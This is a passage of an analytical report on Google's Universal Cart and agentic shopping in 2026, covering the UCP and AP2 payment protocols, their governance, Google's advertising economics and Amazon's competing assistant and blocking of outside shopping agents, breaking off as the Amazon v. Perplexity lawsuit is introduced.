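# Google's position in agentic shopping at the Universal Cart announcement of May 2026

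## What Universal Cart is and what agentic shopping means

Universal Cart is Google's shopping cart for products from many retailers. A shopper can add a handbag from one shop and a lip gloss from another, come back days later, and pay either through Google or on the shop's site. Google announced the cart on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its yearly developer conference, and launched it in the United States on 15 October. *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (Google, 2026) describes the cart as connecting the company's earlier work on product listings, payments and software agents. By Google's count, people shop across its services more than a billion times a day.

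Commentators disagreed about Universal Cart as soon as it was announced. Shopifreaks' *Google launches Universal Cart that follows you* rated it well above Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying inside ChatGPT, which opened in 2025 and closed within months. The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* (2026) described the cart as Google's bid to become the default middleman of online commerce, and left open whether retailers would treat it as a sales channel or a threat. Other commentators thought companies such as Amazon, which own both the store and the software, were better placed. Some doubted that people would ever let AI shop for them.

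Part of this disagreement is over the term "agentic shopping." It loosely means shopping in which AI software carries out steps for the buyer, but writers use it for at least three different things.

### One charger, bought three ways

Suppose a shopper needs a USB-C charger. She asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, what wattage her laptop takes and which models have good reviews. Then she goes to a shop's website, adds the charger to her basket and types in her card number. This is AI-assisted shopping, in which the software influences what she buys but the shop handles the sale as usual.

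Now suppose Gemini shows her the charger with a "Buy" button under it. She taps the button, checks the price and address on a Google Pay screen, and confirms. The shop receives the order and ships it. With native checkout, she pays inside the chat or search page without opening the shop's site, but she still approves the purchase herself.

The last version is a delegated purchase. She instructs an AI agent, meaning software that carries out a task over several steps, to buy a 65-watt charger from either of two brands for no more than $30. On Thursday night the agent finds a suitable one for $27 and buys it, and she learns of the purchase from the receipt.

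Native checkout mostly affects the shop, which loses a visit to its site and any other sales it might have made there, while delegation affects the buyer, who no longer reviews the purchase before paying. A shopper may accept native checkout but refuse delegation, so figures for one are weak evidence about the other, and figures for AI-assisted shopping are even weaker evidence about either.

The name of Google's "agentic checkout" feature, released in November 2025, suggests more delegation than the feature involves. As Google explains it to users, the shopper sets a target price for an item and gets a notification when the price falls that far. She then reviews the product, address and card, and taps "Buy for me with GPay". An agent then visits the shop's website, confirms that the price still matches and places the order. If the price has gone up, the purchase fails. PPC Land's *Google's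 Universal Cart wants to follow you everywhere you shop* (2026) credits the feature with "autonomous purchase capability" but also notes that it required explicit confirmation. The agent enters the order, but the shopper has already approved one product at one price on a Google page, so for her the process amounts to native checkout.

### From adding an item to paying for it

The cart's first function is to keep items saved in different Google services in one place. *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google's launch example, in which a shopper saves a Steve Madden handbag in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, and later adds a Quince sweater and an Ulta Beauty lip gloss in the Gemini app. All three items appear in the same cart in both services. Google also planned in May to let shoppers add items while watching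 YouTube or reading Gmail.

Once an item is in the cart, Google's software monitors it using the Shopping Graph, the company's catalogue of more than 60 billion product listings, and alerts the shopper when the price drops or a sold-out item returns. In May, Google also promised price histories and a check on whether the items in the cart work together. In its example, someone building a first PC adds parts from several retailers, and the cart would flag a part that did not work with the others and suggest a replacement. No single retailer is well placed to make that check when the parts come from different shops.

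Universal Cart can also help shoppers choose which card to use. Google built it on Google Wallet, its app for storing payment cards and loyalty passes, so it can show when one saved card earns more on a purchase than another. According to the May announcement, the cart also covers loyalty details and merchants' offers.

The shopper then pays in one of two ways. At participating shops, she can use Google Pay inside the cart, which is called native checkout. Otherwise, she transfers her items to the shop's own cart and pays there. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) describes this transfer as one-way. A purchase completed on the shop's site is AI-assisted shopping, even though it began in Google's cart. A count of "Universal Cart sales" would therefore have to separate the two kinds of purchase to show how many people pay through Google.

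On both routes the shop stays the merchant of record, the business that is legally the seller and is responsible for the order. If the sweater arrives torn, the shopper takes it up with Quince. Google does not become the seller, though it might if it ran its own marketplace. The merchant of record owns the transaction but not necessarily the customer relationship, although Shopifreaks concluded that the store owns both. Rijo points out that Google now holds the basket, along with the price alerts and promo codes that a shop would once have used to bring back a hesitant customer.

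### What the Universal Commerce Protocol does

Google's software has to get the shop's current price, send the shop the customer's order and pass on the payment. The open standard for this exchange is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with several large retailers and published in January 2026. Without a common standard, every shop would have to build a separate connection to each AI service.

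*Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) walks through a purchase from a demonstration flower shop. The shop publishes a file at a fixed address on its website, listing what its systems can do (check out, apply discounts, arrange delivery) and which payment services it accepts. An agent reads the file and sends an order for a bouquet of red roses. The shop's server opens a checkout session and replies with a reference number, a total of $35.00 and a status showing that the order is ready to complete. The agent then submits the discount code "10OFF", and the server returns a new total of $31.50. The shop's server calculates both totals, so the shop keeps control of its prices, stock and discounts.

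Some orders can't be completed through this exchange alone. UCP's *Checkout Capability* gives two examples: a furniture shop may want the buyer to pick a delivery slot, or a shop may want extra verification on anything over $500. In both cases, the shop's server returns a link to the shop's own pages, where the buyer finishes the order.

UCP handles all this one shop at a time. *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* (Gupta, 2026) announced a cart function for the protocol in March that let agents gather several items from a single store. Universal Cart collects products from many stores on Google's side, but the sweater and the lip gloss still become two orders with two sellers.

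The checkout specification requires the buyer to finalise the order by hand on a trusted screen, unless the payment extension described next is in use. UCP by itself therefore supports native checkout but doesn't let an agent complete a purchase without the buyer.

### What the Agent Payments Protocol adds

Google first published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to its documentation, card payment relies on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy" on a website they trust. When software clicks instead, the shop cannot tell whether the customer really asked for the item, and it is unclear who should bear the loss if the agent misunderstood. AP2 addresses the first problem directly and the second only in part.

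AP2's main tool is the mandate, a digital record of what the buyer authorised. Each mandate carries a cryptographic signature, so anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the card. Either kind can be "open", meaning it sets limits, or "closed", meaning it approves one finished order.

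If the person buying the charger is present, closed mandates are enough. The shop signs its offer, the buyer sees and approves that exact offer, and the signed mandates go out. The payment mandate contains a hash of the offer, a fingerprint computed from its text, so nobody can use a payment approved for the charger on another order.

The delegated version takes more steps:

1. The buyer approves her limits in advance, and this produces open mandates. They also contain the agent's public key, so that other software cannot use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
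2. The agent finds the $27 charger and obtains the shop's signed offer.
3. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them along with the buyer's open ones.
4. The shop checks the order against every limit on the goods, and the card companies check the payment against every limit on the money. If anything fails, they refuse.

The agent may present another open mandate only after receiving a rejection for the last one, so it can't use permission to buy one charger to buy three. AP2's designers also treat the agent itself as a possible attacker, so the screen where the buyer gives consent must run on ordinary, predictable code without a language model.

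UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* adds these steps to the checkout session. Once the shop and platform have agreed to use AP2, the shop must reject any order without a mandate. The buyer's bank or card network can issue a credential that signs for her, or the platform can sign with its own key after she consents. If the platform signs, the shop has to place a lot of trust in Google, as the intermediary, to confirm that the buyer agreed.

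Mandates can show that the buyer allowed a 65-watt charger under $30, but a badly made $29 charger also meets those limits. The specification lets the parties use mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute but leaves it to others to settle. In May, heise online's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) called liability for autonomous purchases legally unclear.

A shop that only wants a "Buy" button in AI Mode or Gemini doesn't need AP2. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends UCP for this, with AP2 added for purchases made while the buyer is absent. It describes truly delegated buying as coming "in the near future".

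### The May promise and the product

Much of what Google showed in May already worked, including the checkout on which the cart was built. According to PPC Land's timeline, Target and Walmart had enabled checkout inside AI Mode and the Gemini app in January, and a "Buy" button appeared in ordinary Search results on 5 May, on a listing for a Wayfair sofa. The cart was new, and Google only demonstrated it in May. The Next Web reported that it was rolling out in the US on the day of the announcement, but Google gave the date as "this summer", with YouTube and Gmail to follow.

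Universal Cart did not launch over the summer. On 15 October, *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026) announced its US launch in Search and the Gemini app. The launch included the shared cart, price and stock alerts, card suggestions and both payment routes, along with promo codes. Google named Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair and many Shopify merchants as places to try the simplified checkout.

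Google had planned the cart for four services, but it launched only in Search and Gemini, without YouTube and Gmail. EconoTimes' *Google Brings Universal Cart to Search and Gemini in U.S. Rollout* (2026) noted that Google gave no schedule for the other two, and Rijo noted that Google did not say whether it had delayed or dropped them. Rijo also found no mention of the compatibility checks. That is weaker evidence that they were missing, since a short launch post can leave out a feature that exists, but Google had featured the PC example prominently in May and had strong reason to repeat it if the feature was ready.

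Google had promised to bring native checkout to Canada and Australia "in the coming months". Quintet (2026), in *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada*, reported on 4 November that Canadians could buy from lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, Simons and some Shopify merchants without leaving Google. Google's help page for merchants now covers Australia too.

Agent payments did not arrive until mid-November. In May, Google had said that AP2 would come first to Gemini Spark, a personal agent for paying subscribers that runs errands in the background. Over the summer, Spark expanded to more countries and became able to use shoppers' logged-in accounts in Chrome (Thurrott, *Google's Gemini Spark agent expands to more countries*). Google renamed it Tasks in October, and on 17 November made it free in six countries and able to make purchases (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle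 task requests for free*). Card payments by the agent began in the US only (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). These purchases run on AP2. Card networks supply a digital token in place of the card number, and the user can set a hard spending cap beforehand (Newsroom America, 2026, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*). On 19 November, Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) showed a new Google Wallet page where people can review Gemini's purchases for them, in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*.

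AP2's addition to Gemini does not establish how often the agent buys without the buyer's final approval, because AP2 covers purchases made with the buyer present as well as those made without. The spending cap fits delegated purchasing, but the buyer took part in the example given by Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who announced the update. Gemini compared USB-C chargers, asked the buyer about wattage and colour, found a code worth $10 and checked out through Google Pay.

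By Thanksgiving on 26 November, Universal Cart had been open for only six weeks and Gemini's agent payments for nine days. This limits what anyone could learn from the first holiday season.

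## The case for Google: reach, catalogue and an open standard

Those who rated Google highly in May mostly pointed to advantages it had before Universal Cart. Shoppers already used Google to look for products, and some had a card saved with it. Shops already sent it their prices and stock levels, and several of the largest had helped write the protocol that connects their checkouts to Google's software. On this view, Google only had to add a way to pay where people were already looking, whereas a newcomer such as OpenAI had to persuade them to shop somewhere new.

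Google's executives made much the same argument. Vidhya Srinivasan, the vice president for advertising and commerce, wrote in the announcement that Google had spent years laying the "building blocks" of agentic commerce, but that its full potential was "still unfolding". AdExchanger's *Google Wants To Do Your Shopping For You At GML This Year* (2026) reported that Dan Taylor, vice president of global ads, told a press briefing the same week that AI was moving in 2026 from potential to "everyday reality". Ashish Gupta, who runs merchant shopping, called Google "a matchmaker, connecting shoppers directly with businesses". This is also a sales pitch to shops, because a matchmaker sells no stock of its own and a shop can join without sending its orders through a rival retailer.

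### Where shoppers already look

In November 2025 the research firm Bizrate Insights asked US digital shoppers where they discover products. Search engines such as Google and Bing were a top channel for 59% of them, and AI chat tools for 12%. EMARKETER's *Google expands push into agentic shopping with Universal Cart* cited the survey as evidence that Google's dominance of search could give it an advantage over other AI platforms. However, the survey measured discovery rather than purchases, so the 59% would include a shopper who finds a charger on Google and buys it on Amazon.

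Chatbots were also slow to close the gap. Forrester's *Agentic Commerce’s Success Centers On Overcoming Key Frontiers In Consumer Trust* reported that 18% of US consumers discovered products through answer engines, AI services that reply directly to a question, in February 2025 and 19% in October. This slow growth helps Google in traditional search much more than in AI shopping, because its own AI features need some of the same reluctant people.

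Google gets round this by putting the AI where people already search. AI Mode had passed 75 million daily users by February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), but Google has not relied on people choosing to open it. The "Buy" button moved into ordinary search results two weeks before the cart's announcement. By November, Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, described AI Mode, traditional Search and AI Overviews (the summaries that Google writes above its links) as becoming one product. Someone who has never sought out a chatbot may therefore end up shopping with one after typing "65-watt charger" into the usual search box.

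Gupta did not settle whether shoppers will pay inside AI chats. AdExchanger asked directly whether people want to shop there, given that OpenAI had withdrawn its checkout from ChatGPT. Gupta answered that "more and more people are coming to AI surfaces to shop" and that their queries were getting much richer. Gupta was describing AI-assisted shopping. A long, detailed query about gas grills is good evidence that someone wants advice on grills, but rather weak evidence that they want to buy one in the chat.

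Shoppers trusted Google more than the AI companies but less than retailers. EMARKETER cites a September 2025 survey by the consultancy Bain that asked whom people would trust to handle a purchase from start to finish, which is close to delegated purchase. In the survey, 25% trusted retailers' own AI tools, 16% trusted Google and other technology companies, and 7% trusted AI platforms such as ChatGPT. Jason Grunberg, chief marketing officer of the fraud-prevention company Forter, also placed Google ahead of OpenAI in a June interview with Modern Retail (2026). He thought Google's long standing gave it an advantage over newer AI companies, including for future agents that buy on a customer's behalf. But he saw the cart as an experiment and questioned whether shoppers would use one confined to Google's own services.

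The Next Web was less impressed by Google's head start and described the company as "racing to keep pace". The Qwen assistant already had 300 million monthly users on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, and Amazon had just added its own assistant to the search bar.

### The billion figure

Google opened the May announcement with its largest claim about reach: "People shop across Google more than a billion times a day". PPC Land reworded this as Google processing more than a billion "shopping interactions" a day. Srinivasan (2026), in *Universal Cart などショッピングをサポートする新たな機能の紹介*, the Japanese version of the announcement, wrote that people use Google Shopping more than a billion times a day worldwide. Google Shopping is one service, while "across Google" could also include ordinary searches, YouTube videos and conversations with Gemini.

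Neither version of the announcement defines an occasion of shopping. If each product search counts as one, a woman who searches for sofas thirty times adds thirty to the total, whether or not she buys one. The figure is not a count of buyers or orders. According to the Japanese version, it also covers the whole world, although Universal Cart launched only in the United States.

A billion daily shopping occasions could produce very different sales totals, depending on how many end in a native checkout. If 0.01% did, at $100 each, shops would receive 100,000 orders and $10 million a day. At 1%, they would receive 10 million orders and $1 billion a day. The $100 and both rates are hypothetical, and Google has published neither rate. If a fifth of the occasions took place in the United States, the lower estimate there would be $2 million a day.

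Google's reach is the same at both rates, but sales differ by a factor of a hundred. People who think Google is the favourite and people who think agentic shopping is a fad can both accept the figure of a billion. They disagree about what share of those occasions will end with the shopper paying through Google, and the May announcement gives no evidence about that share.

The rate also helps put larger forecasts in perspective. The Next Web cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that agentic commerce could be a $5 trillion market by 2030. If that means yearly sales, it equals about 137 million orders a day at $100 each, or nearly 14% of Google's billion daily occasions. McKinsey was estimating a whole market, and "agentic commerce" may cover much AI-assisted shopping, so the 14% is not a forecast for Google's checkout. But it shows how much behaviour would have to change before sums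 of that size passed through AI checkouts.

### The catalogue and the saved cards

To recommend a charger, an assistant needs data on which shops sell it, at what price, and whether it is in stock. Forrester argues that without comprehensive and accurate product data, agentic commerce will remain a mediocre tool for discovering products while people keep buying elsewhere. Google's Shopping Graph, its catalogue of product listings, is an advantage here. Search Engine Land's *Google Search Universal Cart, expands UCP and AP2* reported in May that the catalogue had grown to 60 billion listings from 50 billion earlier in the year.

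Keeping the catalogue current is harder than making it large, because prices and stock change all day. According to PPC Land, 2 billion of the more than 50 billion listings received hourly updates when Google described the catalogue in November 2025. That is at most 4%, though Google has reason to refresh popular products more often than obscure ones. A stale listing does limited damage because the shop's own server still sets the final price.

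Shops supply much of this data themselves, and Google has given them new reasons to improve it. Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), published the day after the cart's announcement, introduced a report that compares a brand's visibility in Google's AI results with that of similar brands. It also introduced extra fields for describing products in the conversational way that people now search. A brand that sees it is trailing its competitors will probably fill in these fields, which improves Google's catalogue at the brand's expense. A rival AI company would have to persuade the same shops to do this work again.

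A saved card makes checkout easier. A shopper who finds a lamp at a small shop she has never used would normally have to enter her address and card number, and perhaps open an account. With native checkout, she confirms details that Google Wallet already holds. The advantage is probably greatest for shops like this one, because a regular Walmart customer already has a card on file there and saves only a few taps. Google also announced in May that Google Pay would offer instalments through the buy-now-pay-later companies Affirm and Klarna.

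Shops have to do some work to join. PPC Land reported that the early version of the checkout passed the shop a card number stored in Google Wallet, and that the shop's payment company had to meet Google's requirements, a condition not every merchant met. But a shop did not have to add a Google Pay button to its own website first. The May announcement gave no figure for how many shoppers have a card ready to use, and shoppers without one must type in their details for their first purchase through Google, as they would anywhere else.

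### Who backs the protocol, and who controls it

Google's remaining advantage was the list of companies backing its standard, UCP. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) points out that fifty AI services and fifty shops would need 2,500 separate connections without a common standard, whereas with UCP each would build only one. Shops and AI services both want the standard that gives them access to the most of the other. An early lead can therefore attract more adopters, which is why the backers mattered so much to Google's supporters.

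Google developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. More than 20 other companies endorsed it at its launch in January 2026, including the retailers Best Buy, The Home Depot, Macy's and Zalando, and the payments companies Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe.

On 24 April the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) project announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined its Tech Council, which decides on changes to the specification. Rijo calls Amazon's arrival the surprise, because eight months earlier Amazon had blocked Google's and several AI companies' crawlers, the programs that read websites automatically. In the release, Srinivasan said she was proud to see the industry "come together around this shared, open standard". The release also made the stronger claim that the industry was converging on UCP as the single standard for agentic commerce.

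That claim was too strong. Stripe had written the competing Agentic Commerce Protocol with OpenAI, and Microsoft had launched its own checkout in Copilot three days before UCP appeared. Companies of this size can join several rival efforts at once, and they might join a council like this one either to support the standard or to monitor it. Amazon's seat gives it a say in how the protocol develops, but the release contained no promise that Amazon would sell through Google, and Amazon was not among the shops that Google named for Universal Cart in May or October.

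Control of the protocol is also concentrated in Google and Shopify, although it is called open. Under the project's *Governance* rules in spring 2026, the two founders each had four votes on the Tech Council, and other organisations shared four elected seats. Decisions needed a majority, so the founders together could pass or block anything. Rijo counts sixteen possible seats after the April expansion. If the founders kept four each, they would hold half, enough to block a change but one vote short of passing it.

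A Governing Council sits above the Tech Council and can veto its decisions and remove its members. Google and Shopify each have one of its three votes, and the third belongs to a member elected every year from any organisation. That seat is empty for the first year, and Google casts its vote by proxy, which according to the rules is meant to speed up early growth. Google therefore has two of the three votes and could overrule Shopify and everyone else while the protocol takes shape.

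This matters less because Google published the specification under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and change it, so unhappy members could leave and develop their own version. The proxy is also temporary. Still, a retailer that backed UCP because it believed the standard was neutral has reason to check who holds the votes. The arrangement helps Google's prospects, at least for as long as the other members tolerate it.

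Endorsing a protocol is easy, and in May there was little sign of shops using UCP. Originality.ai, which makes tools for checking web content, searched more than 3 million websites for the UCP profile and found it on 26. PPC Land (2026) reported that none of these was the main website of a company on the launch list. The scan could not detect private connections, and Target and Walmart were already taking orders through Google. It probably missed public profiles as well, because it used PublicWWW, a search engine for the code of web pages, and a shop can publish its profile without mentioning it on any page. Even so, EMARKETER independently described native checkout that month as live at a "mere handful" of retailers.

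Lumar's *UCP profile* (2026) reports that Shopify switched UCP on by default for all its stores on 17 June, and that by late August this decision accounted for all measurable use of the protocol on the web. When the next version of the specification came out, Shopify added support across its storefronts without any change to existing integrations. This is a large gain for Google's side, but it shows one platform's commitment and is little evidence of support among shop owners, many of whom may not know that they have a UCP profile.

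Anyone can implement the protocol, but a profile does not put a shop into Google's checkout, because Google decides which shops sell through Google. Rijo (2026), in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*, reported in October that US merchants could choose between native checkout and the transfer of carts to their own sites only once Google had selected them. The hub where merchants make that choice will not reach Canada and Australia until 2027.

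### How Google earns if agents rarely buy

Google can profit from AI shopping even if almost nobody delegates a purchase, because it sells advertising. Most search advertisers pay when someone clicks. If a shopper asks AI Mode about grills, clicks an ad and buys on the manufacturer's website, Google earns its money from the click, before she checks out. EMARKETER expected more than 79 million Americans to shop with an AI platform in 2026, with 95% of the resulting online sales taking place on retailers' own sites. That forecast is bad for native checkout but doesn't threaten Google's income from clicks.

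Google began showing shopping ads in AI Mode in February and added several formats in May. In one of these, Direct Offers, a merchant uploads discounts, local coupons and other incentives, and Google's software chooses or combines them to suit each search. Taylor's example at the briefing was a grill manufacturer that offers 10% off and adds a free accessory if the shopper needs more persuading. Google's software decides how much to offer each shopper, within limits the merchant sets in advance.

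Another format puts an AI-written explanation of the product in the ad and lets the shopper ask questions. Taylor thought this suited purchases that take some research, such as household appliances. A third, Business Agents for Leads, puts a chatbot trained on the advertiser's website into the ad. In Google's demonstration, a prospective student asks about a university, and the chatbot quickly requests her contact details, which go to the admissions office. AdExchanger remarked that users might take such an ad for a neutral source of information. This format gives the advertiser a valuable lead even though no purchase takes place.

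Native checkout also supports Google's advertising business. Google said on 20 May that shoppers would soon be able to check out within Direct Offers and YouTube shopping ads if the brand had connected to UCP. Retailers that connect can also show loyalty points and members' discounts in their ads, which gives advertisers a reason to adopt the protocol whatever they think of AI agents.

A shorter checkout could lead advertisers to pay more per click. Suppose a lamp shop makes $50 on each lamp and two of every hundred people who click its ad buy one. The shop earns $100 from those hundred clicks, so it can pay up to $1 for each. If a "Buy" button in the ad raises sales to three per hundred clicks, the limit rises to $1.50. Competing shops could raise their bids for the same reason, so much of the gain could go to Google even if it charges no fee on the sale. This depends on the button increasing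 sales, and in May the formats were too new for anyone to know whether it would.

Unfinished purchases are valuable too. Shoppers abandon close to 70% of online carts, according to PPC Land. Shops have long used the contents of those carts for retargeting, or showing people ads for things they nearly bought. On the day Universal Cart launched, MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) pointed out that the cart would change both ad targeting and where this data is held. Google learns what a shopper wants when she saves a handbag in its cart, even if she never buys it.

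Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors in April that agentic experiences were "additive" to existing shopping behaviour, PPC Land reported. That would suit Google's ad business, because people who search as before and also chat with Gemini can see ads in both places. Widespread delegation of purchases to agents would suit it less. A video ad or a free accessory would not sway an agent that buys a $27 charger within limits its owner set days earlier. Google might find new ways to charge for a place on the agent's shortlist, but its present advertising business depends on people who are looking at a screen and can still change their minds.

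### Alphabet's results since May

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported two sets of quarterly results since the announcement. In July's *Q2 2026 earnings call*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), said revenue from "Search and other", which includes search advertising, had grown 17% in a year. For the third quarter the growth was 12%, to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Pichai credited the company's AI investments with the fastest growth in search queries for five years, and said the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users.

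Those numbers support the claim about reach better than the claim about money. Queries grew faster while revenue from them grew more slowly. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on ads rose 8% in the third quarter, against 11% over the first nine months of the year, and that the average price of a click rose 4%. Together these account for roughly all of the 12% growth. A single slower quarter can have many causes, and 12% growth is hardly a sign of trouble for a business of this size, but the richer queries Gupta described have not so far made search revenue grow faster.

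The results contain almost no information about shopping. Alphabet reports search revenue as a single figure that does not separate shopping ads from other ads, so outsiders cannot work out how much the AI shopping formats bring in. Universal Cart cannot have contributed to either quarter, because it opened to the public fifteen days after the third quarter closed on 30 September.

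## The case for Amazon and other companies that own the store

People who favoured Amazon in May 2026 thought it had an easier task than Google. Amazon already had the checkout, the warehouses and the delivery vans, but it needed an assistant good enough to stop its customers from going elsewhere for shopping help. Google already had the shoppers and needed to give them a way to pay.

Suppose the woman who needs a USB-C charger starts on Amazon. If she bought her laptop there, Amazon's assistant can look up the model instead of asking about wattage. It can read the price and stock from the systems that will take her order. Her card and address are on file, and the delivery estimate comes from the company that will deliver the parcel. A general assistant has to get all this information from others, and some of it may be missing or out of date.

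Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in autumn 2025 that outside shopping agents offered no personalisation or shopping history and often got prices and delivery estimates wrong, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. In spring 2026 he still thought the experience "just hasn't gotten great with these third-party horizontal agents yet", as quoted in AdExchanger's *Is Agentic Commerce An Oasis Or Mirage?*. Jassy has a commercial interest in protecting Amazon's store, but AdExchanger's writer, who tests shopping bots, agreed with him. The writer found that the bots often recommended unavailable products and that they presented wrong product details as fact.

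In the week after Google's announcement, an anonymous commerce executive distinguished two kinds of agent in Digiday's *Google’s latest commerce moves deepen the battle over agentic shopping*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make "horizontal agents", general assistants that handle shopping among many other tasks. Amazon and Walmart make "vertical agents", which work within one area of commerce. The executive thought Google had a better chance than OpenAI, but that competition between the two mattered less than competition between general assistants and stores.

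A store's record of a shopper's past orders is very useful when she is buying detergent, coffee or printer ink, but nearly useless when she is buying her first sofa. Groceries suit a vertical agent especially well. Instacart's chief executive, Chris Rogers, told investors that its assistant might warn a shopper about gluten in her cart, which requires knowing that she avoids it.

### Amazon's offer in May 2026

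On 13 May, six days before Google announced Universal Cart, Amazon announced that its search bar would answer some queries with AI-written comparisons and suggestions, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported. The new assistant, Alexa for Shopping, replaced a chatbot called Rufus. Amazon (2025) counted 250 million customers who had used Rufus that year, but they had to click an icon to open it. The new answers appear by default, so people no longer have to decide to use an assistant. Google was making much the same change to its own search box.

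According to The Agentic Commerce Frontier (2026), an industry newsletter, Alexa for Shopping can compare products, track prices, manage the cart and set up recurring purchases. A recurring purchase comes close to a delegated one, because the customer chooses the product and the interval once and the orders then repeat without her. But it leaves the software almost nothing to choose, which may be why people tolerate it. Amazon also introduced a page called About You, where customers can see and edit the purchases, searches, reviews and conversations that shape its recommendations.

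The same week, Amazon extended its 30-minute delivery service, Amazon Now, to millions of people in and around Atlanta, Dallas, Philadelphia and Seattle. Amazon (2026) had already reported in its first-quarter results that it had delivered more than a billion items the same day or overnight since the start of the year. Google has no warehouses, so the delivery speed of a purchase through its cart depends on the individual shop.

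Amazon's weak point was range, because some brands sell only on their own sites and a customer who wants one of them has to leave. Amazon responded with Shop Direct, which shows products it does not sell among its own search results. If the customer asks, a feature called Buy for Me uses an agent to place the order on the brand's website. For her, this is much like native checkout, because she has chosen the item and told Amazon to buy it. CRN described Buy for Me as covering only "select products".

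The arrangement is more awkward for the brand. Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, quoted in Retail TouchPoints' *Google Adds New Agentic Shopping Features as OpenAI Pivots* (2026), warned merchants that a competitor could easily get between them and their customers, even at the moment of payment. A lamp maker whose orders come through Buy for Me shows Amazon, which sells other makers' lamps, what its customers want. Google's "matchmaker" pitch is more appealing to such a brand because Google would not compete for the sale.

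### How Amazon keeps other companies' agents out

Amazon sends an agent to other companies' stores but has tried to keep their agents out of its own store. Its mildest measure is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the automated programs it does not want visiting. In August 2025 Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to the file, including Google's and Meta's, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who spotted the change, thought Amazon was trying to stop AI companies from training models on its data but had acted too late.

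Modern Retail (2025) reported that in November Amazon also barred the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live information for a user's question. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* pointed out that the file Amazon used to do this has no legal force and that bots can ignore it. But a bot that obeys it cannot check Amazon's current prices. When Jassy complained again in 2026 that outside agents got prices wrong, Amazon's own rules were partly responsible, at least for goods on Amazon.

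Amazon defends the policy by comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It argues that an agent that buys from other businesses should identify itself and stay away when asked. Amazon also says that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, gave Amazon customers a much worse shopping experience. The principle that businesses can refuse agents is reasonable, and it would also apply to Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, so brands should be able to keep it off their sites.

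Amazon has commercial reasons too. Its advertising brought in $68 billion in 2025, around 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Brands pay for sponsored listings because people see them while browsing, and a customer who sends an agent sees far fewer. Perplexity has argued in court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026), *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Scot Wingo, who runs a company that prepares retailers for AI shopping, told Modern Retail that Amazon wanted to be the internet's "front door" and would fight for that position for quite a while.

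Jassy has nevertheless left room for a deal. In October 2025 he said he expected Amazon to work with outside agents eventually and spoke of finding "the right exchange of value", as Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner* (2025) reported. The blocks may therefore be partly a bargaining position. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, written after the two companies became partners, described a hypothetical scenario in which OpenAI's failed Instant Checkout returned as an Amazon buy button. A general assistant with Amazon's stock and delivery behind it would be a harder rival for Google than either company alone.

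The conflict between Amazon and outside shopping agents showed little sign of easing after May. In September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop for its user, and declined Amazon's request to be excluded. Amazon began blocking Muse within days. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes a pop-up telling Muse's users that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords. Both companies had joined UCP's Tech Council in April, so membership evidently does not oblige a store to admit another member's agent. TechSpot reported that Amazon was also working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

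### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has also gone to court to enforce its policy. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things at the customer's request. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, broke the store's terms of service, and violated both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

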